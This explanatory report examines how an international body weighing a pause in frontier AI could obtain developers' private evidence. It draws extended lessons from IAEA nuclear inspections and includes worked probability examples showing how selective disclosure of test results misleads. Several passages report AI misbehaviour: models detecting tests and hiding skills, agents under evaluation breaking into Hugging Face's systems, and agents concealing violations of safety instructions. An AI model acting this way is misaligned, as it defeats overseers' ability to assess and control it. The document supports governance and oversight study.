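# How an international body could see the private evidence held by frontier AI developers

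## What a body deciding on a pause would need to know, and who holds it

A pause in frontier AI development would temporarily halt, or greatly slow, the training of the most capable AI models. The idea became widely known in 2023, when Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In 2026 a group of national leaders and one of the largest AI companies asked for an international organisation to oversee the technology. Such an organisation would face a practical difficulty as well as political ones, because a few companies hold most of the facts it would need.

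An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called weights. A company trains the model by adjusting those weights over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, then tests it, adds safeguards and decides whether to release it. Frontier developers are the companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability, and they accumulate records at every stage of this process. Private evidence means facts about their models and conduct that outsiders cannot observe unless the developer, an insider or a state supplies them. A deciding body means any international body that would decide whether to pause frontier AI development or computing. No such body exists today, and no worldwide institution has a right to see the information it would need.

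Few organizations hold this evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. A developer's home state is the state whose law governs it and which can restrict what it shares abroad. The United States and China are the home states that matter most, because their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

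### The kinds of private evidence

A body deciding on a pause would need more than one record to judge what the most capable models can do, including those no customer has seen; whether the safeguards work; how soon a more capable model will arrive; and, once a pause began, whether everyone was complying.

| Evidence | What it consists of | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Saved versions of a model from points in its training | How fast is capability rising, and when did a dangerous ability appear? |
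| Safeguards-off models | Versions without refusals or filters | What could the model do for someone who stole it or got past its safeguards? |
| Internal test results | The developer's own scores, published or not | What did the developer know, and when? |
| Training and computing records | Logs of which chips ran, for how long and on which job | Is a larger model on its way? Is a pause holding? |
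| Agent transcripts | Step-by-step records of an AI agent's actions and written reasoning | How did the agent reach its result, and did it break instructions on the way? |
| Incident logs | Records of failures, intrusions and near misses | How often do things go wrong outside planned tests? |
| Staff judgements | Memos, messages and objections from engineers and safety researchers | What worries the people closest to the model that no test measures? |

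The publicly released version of a model is a poor substitute for the safeguards-off version and for checkpoints saved during training. If a released model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, a tester learns something about its safeguards but very little about what it could explain without them. Testers need the safeguards-off version to measure that, though they also need the ordinary version, and enough time to try to break it, to judge the danger to the public. Training is also over by the time a model is released, whereas a decision to pause would mostly concern models still in training or used only within the company. By comparing two checkpoints taken a month apart in the same training run, a deciding body could learn something about how fast the model's capabilities were growing, which it couldn't learn from the finished model.

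Some questions require looking inside the model. Researchers can train a classifier, a small program that sorts inputs into categories, on a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works, to try to predict things such as whether the model is being honest. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access than customers get. One reason to want such methods is that, according to the panel's report, some models can detect when they are being tested. Such a model could hide a dangerous skill during the test.

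Transcripts matter because an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools, can reach a correct result by forbidden means. This is a practical concern, since agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. The damage to a victim doesn't show whether an agent did either, so anyone who wants to confirm it has to follow the agent's steps and written reasoning. Even the reasoning may not accurately describe what drove the behaviour.

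Computing records contain almost nothing about what a model has learned, but they are hard to do without for judging what comes next, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. Incident logs tell the reader little unless the company also gives the total number of runs, since ten serious failures in a thousand agent runs is a very different finding from ten in ten million. Staff judgements are the weakest evidence in the table. Employees see only part of what happens at the company and may have grievances or own shares in it, but they also know which tests their colleagues dropped and why.

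### How the evidence gets out

Evidence can get from a developer to an outsider by six routes. The simplest is a declaration, a formal statement by a state or company of what it has and does, which others then check. A declaration takes little effort and can cover everything, but the party being checked writes it.

In testing, outsiders put their own questions to the model, often through pre-deployment access (use of the model before its release), but the developer usually chooses the version, the dates and the accompanying documents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which makes their results less rigorous.

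In an inspection, outsiders visit a site to examine machines and records and talk to staff, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do at nuclear facilities. A legal demand is an order from a regulator, court or legislature to hand over material, with a penalty for refusal. It can obtain documents that no company would volunteer, but whoever drafts it must know roughly what to ask for. It is also harder to enforce against a company based in another country, whose government may oppose it.

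Insiders can supply information that nobody knew to ask for. Because they take personal risks in doing so, some laws create protected disclosures, which are reports for which an employer may not retaliate. The last route is state-supplied intelligence, which is information that a government's intelligence services pass to an international body. It does not require the developer's consent, but the government decides what to pass on, may want to embarrass a rival, and will rarely let the body examine its source.

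Someone can therefore block almost every route: the company can block declarations and voluntary tests, its home state can block inspection and foreign legal demands, and the government supplying intelligence can withhold it. The routes are most useful in combination, because a company has a reason to write its declaration carefully if it knows an employee or inspector could contradict it.

A declaration needs separate checks for correctness, meaning that its contents are true, and completeness, meaning that it contains everything it should. Suppose a developer declares three large models and gives test scores for each. Outsiders can check the scores by repeating the tests, but they can't learn from those three models whether the developer has a fourth that it should have declared.

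Evidence of a fourth model has to come from somewhere else, and computing records are one possible source. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips has nine million chip-days available over 90 days. If the declared training runs account for five million and service to customers for three million, one million remain, and an inspector can ask what they were used for. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as repairs, idle time or small experiments. But if the chip count came from someone other than the company, the company did not control the calculation that prompted the question.

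### What selective disclosure does to a test result

Completeness matters as much for test results as for models, and its effect is larger than one might expect. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Before seeing any test results, a deciding body believes there is a 20% chance that a certain model is dangerous. Each test flags a dangerous model 60% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a dangerous model passes 40% of the time and a safe one 90%. For a given model, the test results are independent.

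Suppose first that the body and the developer agree on one test in advance, and the result is clean. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of "dangerous and clean" by the total chance of "clean":

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

The clean result has halved the body's estimate. Now suppose that the developer runs five tests in private and hands over one clean result of its own choosing. The body has learned only that the model did not fail all five. A dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.6⁵, about 0.078, so the developer of a dangerous model will have at least one clean result to show about 92.2% of the time. For a safe model the figure is 99.999%. The estimate becomes:

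(0.2 × 0.92224) / (0.2 × 0.92224 + 0.8 × 0.99999) = 0.1844 / 0.9844 = 18.7%

That is barely below the 20% at which the body started. If instead the developer discloses all five results and all five are clean, the probabilities multiply, to 0.4⁵ = 0.01024 for a dangerous model and 0.9⁵ = 0.59049 for a safe one:

(0.2 × 0.01024) / (0.2 × 0.01024 + 0.8 × 0.59049) = 0.00205 / 0.47444 = 0.4%

| What the body receives | Its chance if the model is dangerous | Its chance if the model is safe | Resulting estimate of danger |
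|---|---|---|---|
| One clean result, test fixed in advance | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| One clean result, chosen by the developer from five | 92.2% | 99.999% | 18.7% |
| Five results, all clean | 1.0% | 59.0% | 0.4% |
| Five results, three of them flags | 34.6% | 0.8% | 91% |

The bottom row shows how a developer can hide danger by choosing which test results to share. On average, a dangerous model in this example fails three of its five tests. A body that saw all five results would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 91%. If the developer shared only one of the two clean results, and reported it accurately, the body would put that probability at 18.7%, or at 10% if it wrongly assumed that this was the only test.

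This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. A developer will produce much the same pattern if it publishes only the tests it considers mature and its staff tend to find fault with tests that gave alarming results. One remedy is to give an outsider the list of tests before anyone runs them, so that the outsider can see which results are missing. Medical journals similarly require researchers to register drug trials in advance.

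Even full disclosure is less informative if the tests are not independent. A dangerous model that can recognise a test may pass all five for the same reason. If the five tests always agree, five clean results are no more informative than one, and the estimate stays at 10%. A deciding body would want different kinds of tests, and some evidence that does not come from tests, such as transcripts from ordinary use.

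The second row of the table is uncomfortably close to present practice. The law requires some disclosures, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. The companies being evaluated also design most of the evaluation methods and set their own risk thresholds for restricting a model's release.

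### Who has asked for an international body

*A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, returns to his programme of speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. His proposal for a "soft pause" button dates from the same month. According to a summary on Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, the button would cut the world's computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years to give humanity more time to prepare. One critic called the idea naive without military enforcement, which he thought would never come. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent.

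The exchange concerned whether anyone could enforce the cut. Knowing when to make it is a separate problem. The power to cut off computing would not let its holder see the models that would be the reason for using it. A cut on that scale would also affect everyone who uses large amounts of computing, most of whom would have done nothing to cause alarm. Whoever decided on it would need evidence about the whole field, not just one company's checkpoints.

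OpenAI and Anthropic both made statements about slowing AI development in June 2026. In a blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing global AI development would probably be a good thing if it were possible. The Anthropic statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* supports a slowdown but, despite the headline, does not mention a new body. The passages Gizmodo quotes from OpenAI describe the organisation's purpose but do not specify what it could demand to see.

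That gap matters more because of the reasons the companies gave. Anthropic based its case on internal evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models train more advanced versions of themselves. Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years, and that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. If they are right, a body deciding on a pause would have to follow that fraction closely, and only the companies can measure it. Both firms also expected to go public in 2026, which gives them a financial interest in how outsiders judge their risks.

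On 21 September 2026, twenty-two leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia and the President of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway had initiated. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks". They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

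This is the most official of the proposals, but it gives little detail on access. The leaders ask companies to give evaluators access, but do not mention whether the evaluators would report to the new institution. They do not ask for a power to pause anything. Their institution would convene states when a model crosses a threshold, but someone would have to tell it that this had happened, and at present the developer would be the first to know. The text is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, 2026). The absence of the United States and China is more serious, because their companies hold nearly all the evidence in question.

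"Sufficient" has no settled meaning either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, does not specify what that means in practice. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, records a meeting on the same problem of about 40 experts, some from frontier developers. It describes current arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared operational definition of access. A developer could grant a week's use of the finished product, with every filter in place, and claim that this was sufficient.

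### The UN panel and its powers

The UN's scientific panel, whose findings appear above, is the closest thing to a worldwide body now operating. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, sets out the Panel's powers and gives it the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel publishes one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and thematic briefs as it sees fit. It may also set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts".

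No clause lets the Panel obtain company data. It cannot inspect a site, call a witness or require a developer to answer a question, and the resolution does not require states to get such material for it. The only paragraph that mentions the private sector in connection with the Panel's work encourages firms, along with states and foundations, to support it through voluntary contributions, which they must make public. The mandate also excludes military AI, so a model that a government had reserved for its armed forces would fall outside it. The rules for the Panel's 40 members protect their independence but give them no additional access. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation.

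Within those limits the Panel has moved quickly, publishing its brief on the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, about two months after the event. In it, the Panel questioned how companies currently train AI agents, but its mandate gave it no right to demand OpenAI's logs for the brief. On the day the brief appeared, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, encouraged outside experts, "including from frontier AI labs & safety institutes", to engage with the Panel (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). A company can decline that invitation without giving a reason. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

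## Nuclear inspectors, state declarations and intelligence

People who want an international body to oversee AI often name the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model. The agency has about 180 member states and began inspecting civilian nuclear plants in the 1960s. Governments must send it declarations, and its inspectors may enter plants, measure material and read records. The UN's AI panel lacks these legal rights. The IAEA has also spent decades dealing with governments that hid facilities, refused entry or gave it intelligence, both accurate and forged.

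### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA uses safeguards to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) did not promise to accept safeguards, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection.

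Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA. Most of these agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, titled *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). The state's first declaration is an initial report on all the nuclear material that the agreement covers, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA uses this report to create an inventory, which it updates as the state reports changes. The state must also run its own accounting system and keep the records for at least five years.

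Inspectors check the declaration mainly by material accounting, which resembles stock-taking in a shop. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves each area, and at intervals its staff measure what is actually there. The IAEA calls the gap between the books and the count "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

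A hypothetical plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and discards 6 kg as measured waste, so its books should show 124 kg. If the count finds 122.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. That may be only measurement error, since an error of 0.25% on the 800 kg received is 2 kg. The IAEA therefore has to give the limits of accuracy with each figure. It takes 8 kg as the rough amount of plutonium needed for one bomb, so the method would probably reveal a loss of that size in this plant. In a plant handling ten times as much, the same percentage error would be 20 kg, which could hide the loss of a bomb's worth. Seals and cameras help compensate for this limit by showing whether anyone has moved material between counts.

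The model agreement provides for three types of inspection.

| Type | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the initial report and any changes since | Anywhere that the report, or inspections to check it, indicate nuclear material | Usually a week |
| Routine | Compare reports with records and verify the material | Agreed points in declared plants, plus the records | 24 hours or a week, depending on the plant; some visits without notice |
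| Special | Fill gaps when the state's information is inadequate | Additional places, after consulting the state | As soon as possible after the consultation |

The state has many protections. It can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the rest. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". It may pass on details only to staff who need them and, where necessary, to its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that take most of its decisions. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the state can have inspectors study it on site without taking a copy. It can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out.

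The IAEA "may make special inspections" if it considers the state's information inadequate, but it gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, and report this to the UN Security Council. No clause lets inspectors enter by force. The IAEA has hardly ever used the procedure. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes two cases, one in North Korea and one in Romania. In Romania in 1992, the IAEA was asked to examine plutonium experiments from the time of the fallen dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and it finished within months.

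### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

During the 1980s inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting. What Iraq had declared was correct but far from complete, and the inspectors had no routine right to look in neighbouring buildings.

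According to an IAEA account of the reforms that followed, the agency had until then focused mainly on what states declared. After Iraq, and then North Korea, its members were persuaded that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. The IAEA could take some of the necessary steps under existing agreements, but others required new legal authority, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to provide it.

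A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more: uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear work. The state may arrange "managed access", covering equipment or restricting movement to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection.

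The wider declaration makes cheating harder because a state must give consistent accounts of many connected activities and materials. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, centrifuge parts and trained staff, and a false entry about any of them may conflict with another state's export records. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea never signed it, and Iran signed it in 2003 but has not ratified it.

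### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. Its initial report, submitted on 4 May, covered a small quantity of plutonium that North Korea said came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990. Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea had done it at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, in a nearly completed plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. In recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a participant said the buildings were bigger than standard reprocessing plants. He said that the inspectors felt uneasy and took many samples, and that North Korea had not realised how much the IAEA's technical abilities had grown because of Iraq.

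The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier forms of plutonium in it, so a plutonium sample shows roughly how long the reactor irradiated the fuel. A sample can also reveal when the plutonium was separated. Reprocessing removes any americium that has built up, and one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, then decays into new americium with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5% of the plutonium-241 will have decayed one year after separation, and about 14% after three years. Waste from a reprocessing campaign should also match the plutonium from that campaign.

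By July 1992 the results no longer matched North Korea's account. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that the plutonium did not match the history North Korea gave for the fuel, and that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other or the claim of a single reprocessing campaign. Mistakes in a first declaration are common, and according to a 1993 IAEA statement, closer investigation normally clears them up. In North Korea it cleared up some minor discrepancies but not the major ones. In January 1993 IAEA officials told the government that they could not rule out additional plutonium, in "grams or kilograms", which could have meant anything from a trivial laboratory quantity to enough for a weapon.

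Examining the waste was a way to find out, because its amount and composition depend on how much fuel a state has reprocessed. According to a history of the IAEA hosted by the United Nations, the United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures that were missing from the initial report. Both were of a type normally used to store nuclear waste, and North Korea had tried to disguise them with planted trees and other camouflage. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies them as Building 500, beside the Radiochemical Laboratory, and the "Old Waste Site".

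IAEA officials had already visited one of the two sites briefly, on 14 September 1992, and had seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level, which they had not seen. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked for a second visit with permission to take samples. North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The IAEA replied that calling a site military did not exempt it from inspection, and that it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites given that its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration.

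The IAEA first found the mismatch through its own measurements of samples that North Korea had let it take. Those measurements showed that something was wrong, and the photographs then showed where to look for an explanation. Without the samples, the IAEA would have been asking to enter a military building on the word of North Korea's main enemy.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The Board met from 22 to 25 February, and the agency's staff showed Board members the American photographs. The Board adopted a resolution in closed session, without a vote, calling access to the two sites "essential and urgent" and asking Blix to report back within a month. On 10 March North Korea replied that it was in a state of semi-war because of a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and could not consider receiving inspectors. Two days later it announced its withdrawal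 from the NPT. In its statement, it called the intelligence an American fabrication and argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise espionage and lead to demands to open one military site after another.

Withdrawal requires three months' notice, so the safeguards agreement still applied. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material. The Board referred both findings to the Security Council. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's inability to verify this was enough for a referral, so the Board did not have to decide whether North Korea had concealed plutonium. It could not have decided that on the evidence it had.

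That was close to the limit of the Board's powers. It could cut off technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but stronger penalties had to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block them. In May 1993 the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its agreement, but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. WISE, an organisation critical of nuclear power, reported that Western lawyers held that the country was therefore still bound by the treaty, while North Korea maintained that it had left and had only suspended the effect of leaving.

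Because of the dispute, the IAEA also lost access that it already had. By November 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), North Korea was refusing to let inspectors return to sites they had routinely inspected. The following year it claimed a "unique" status under the NPT and argued, in a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), that inspectors needed only to confirm that it had diverted nothing since February 1993. Those terms would have prevented inspectors from investigating the earlier period, which had caused the dispute.

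In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA had wanted to set aside certain fuel rods, because measuring them could have shown how long the fuel had been in place and whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load. The Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, a copy of an IAEA document, records that the way North Korea discharged the fuel made it impossible to check the reactor's history. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The deal postponed the full examination of the programme's past until work on the new reactors was well advanced.

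That examination never took place. Around the end of 2002, as the freeze collapsed, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* noted that the agency still could not verify whether the 1992 declaration was complete and correct. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration within about three months of their first visit, but governments could not agree in the next ten years on a response that would settle the matter.

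### When states supply intelligence, or keep it back

The American photographs of Yongbyon were genuine, but ten years later the United States gave the IAEA letters that were not. It did so in early 2003, when it and Britain were accusing Iraq of having revived its nuclear programme. The letters supposedly showed Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. IAEA staff compared them with other correspondence from Niger's government and found mistakes in their form and in the names and offices of the supposed signatories. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic on 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion of Iraq began.

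The IAEA could expose the forgery because it had the documents and something to compare them with. If it had received only a summary stating that reliable intelligence showed a uranium purchase, it could have done little to check the claim. Even a correct finding may achieve little when a powerful government has already decided what to do. ElBaradei had no power to delay a war, and a body without authority over armies would likewise be unable to delay an attack that a state justified with AI evidence.

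States hindered the IAEA in Syria by withholding intelligence. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Israel and the United States had already concluded that it was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, but neither had told the IAEA. The United States did not brief the agency until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

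Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium in their samples. Syria attributed these to Israeli missiles and refused further visits to the site. In 2011 the IAEA finally concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board referred Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing. The governments concerned had kept their evidence secret because telling the IAEA could have alerted Syria, and they may also have doubted that inspections would stop the project. The agency therefore did not see the evidence until those governments no longer needed to keep it secret.

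The IAEA's use of intelligence about Iran raised a question of fairness. From 2005 the United States gave the agency material, reportedly from a laptop taken out of Iran, that described work on explosives, a missile warhead and uranium processing. Iran called the material a forgery. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and that the states that supplied the material had not authorised the agency to give Iran copies. Iran could therefore object that it was being asked to answer accusations based on documents it could not examine. The states also had reason to be cautious, since a complete document can reveal who copied it.

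The IAEA tried to reduce its dependence on any one supplier of information. In 2011 it said its information was broadly credible because it came from more than ten states, the agency's own inquiries and Iran itself, and because the sources were consistent. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003 and continued some activities until 2009. That conclusion supported much of what the disputed documents had suggested, but it came ten years after the agency first received them. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence if several states got their information from the same place, and an outside body may be unable to tell whether they did.

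Since then the IAEA has lost the ability to monitor much of Iran's programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* reported that inspectors returned later that year to facilities the attacks had not affected. A second war began on 28 February 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but could go nowhere else, and that month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

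The IAEA's last firm estimate, now more than a year old, is that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this figure does not describe the present stock, and that an inability to verify is a failure of control, not evidence of diversion. It also reports that the IAEA still does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), an Iranian deputy foreign minister says that inspectors will not reach the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and Iran's conditions have been met.

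### How far the comparison holds for AI

The IAEA deals with governments. In AI, companies hold most of the evidence, and their home states may not know what it contains. A government can't declare a checkpoint it doesn't know exists. Before an agency like the IAEA could receive anything, the United States or China would have to give itself the right to a developer's records and then agree to share them.

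Defenders of the comparison can answer that private companies run many nuclear plants too. INFCIRC/153 makes the state responsible for an accounting system that covers all of them, and the companies admit inspectors because national law requires it. This is a good answer on legal form, and an AI agreement could copy the arrangement. It is less convincing on which states would have to accept inspections. The NPT requires them of states without nuclear weapons and exempts the five that already had such weapons when governments wrote the treaty. A deciding body would most need access to evidence in the states that lead in AI. It would be asking the United States and China to accept obligations closer to those of Japan and Germany under the NPT than to their own.

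*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) plans around this difference. Its proposal, one of several for an international AI authority, puts the United States and China in charge and supports each country's own efforts to check on the other. That may be more realistic than expecting either to defer to a neutral agency. But other countries would have to rely on what the United States and China chose to tell them, as the IAEA did in the case of Syria.

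Another objection is that AI models are harder to measure than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a kilogram of it will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is today, but no instrument measures a model's capability in that way. Test results depend on the questions, the tools the model can use and the tester's skill. A model can also be copied quickly without reducing the original, so a count of models would not balance the way a count of plutonium does.

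The usual reply is to keep accounts of chips and computing instead, much as the IAEA does of uranium. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task in a similar way to the IAEA. Verifiers would confirm that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, then that it has no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. Once they knew which models a company had trained, and with what data and code, they could run whatever tests the agreement required.

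This answers only part of the objection, because accounts of computing could show whether a pause was holding but not whether it was needed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to work out whether a technical limit addressed the danger, and that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been properly tested. Scher and colleagues add that algorithms improve, so models trained with the same amount of computing become more capable over time. A limit on computing would therefore need regular revision, and each revision would require evidence about capability that only the companies have. Nuclear figures are also less exact than they look, as the hypothetical plant with its 20 kg of possible error shows, but nuclear inspectors know roughly how large their error is, and AI testers often don't.

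Inspection could also spread what the agreement was supposed to contain. An inspector with full access to a model's weights might copy them, whereas one checking a stock of plutonium cannot leave with it unnoticed. The nuclear rules suggest a partial solution. An AI body could examine sensitive material on the developer's premises, as the IAEA does with plant designs, or check only what goes into and comes out of a protected process. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty use managed access for similar reasons. But studying a model's internal signals requires more than its inputs and outputs, so the most protective arrangement would rule out some of the most informative tests.

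### Using intelligence from an interested party

A deciding body would probably also depend on intelligence from states to find what companies and governments left out of their declarations. Few countries can track chip shipments, look for hidden data centres from space or recruit sources inside a foreign laboratory, and those that can are competing in AI. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as one possible way to verify an agreement, since states already practise it. They also describe it as more adversarial than the alternatives, harder for third parties to verify and of unclear effectiveness.

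An example with invented numbers shows what such a report might be worth. A deciding body believes that there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden data centre. A rival's intelligence service then reports that it does. The body judges that the service would make this report 60% of the time if the data centre existed. It would also make it 30% of the time if there were none, because it makes mistakes and wants its rival to look guilty. Bayes' rule gives:

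(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.33 = 18%

This is a reason to ask for an inspection but hardly a reason to stop AI development around the world. What happens after the request is more informative:

| Response to the request | Chance if the data centre exists | Chance if it does not | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state refuses | 90% | 40% | 33% |
| Inspectors enter and find signs of it | 90% | 5% | 80% |
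| Inspectors enter and find nothing | 10% | 95% | 2% |

The second and third rows assume that the state's decision to admit inspectors is not itself evidence either way. The inspection does far more than the intelligence report to settle the question, as the samples did in North Korea. A refusal is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear matters one can presume that a state which won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an agreement could make non-cooperation an offence in itself. Making it an offence is safer than presuming a violation, because in the example a refusal leaves the chance of a hidden data centre at only one in three. This is because 40% of innocent states would also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets. If better protection for secrets reduced that share to 10%, a refusal would raise the estimate to 67%. Confidentiality rules are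 usually presented as a concession to the inspected party, but they also make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation by removing innocent reasons to refuse.

The four nuclear cases suggest some conditions for using intelligence. The body would need the original material where possible, as in Iraq, and not just a summary. It would need evidence of its own before making an accusation, as in North Korea. It would have to decide in advance how to use documents that it could not show to the accused. For example, it might use them to choose where to inspect but never as the basis for a finding. No rule of evidence would have helped in Syria, since a state that prefers to act alone can withhold its intelligence.

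Time would be a greater problem for a body inspecting AI developers than it has been for the IAEA. About nine months passed between the first mismatches in North Korea and the Board's finding of non-compliance. The special inspection procedure, at its most urgent, took up the last 51 days. A developer could train and release a new model in those nine months. Nuclear evidence also tends to last. The waste at Yongbyon still held information 30 years after the request to inspect it, when 38 North reported activity there, whereas a company can delete a checkpoint or a log in seconds. An AI agreement would have to require developers to preserve such records from the start, and penalize them for destroying any, even if nobody could prove what the records had contained.

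## Britain's AI Security Institute and voluntary testing before release

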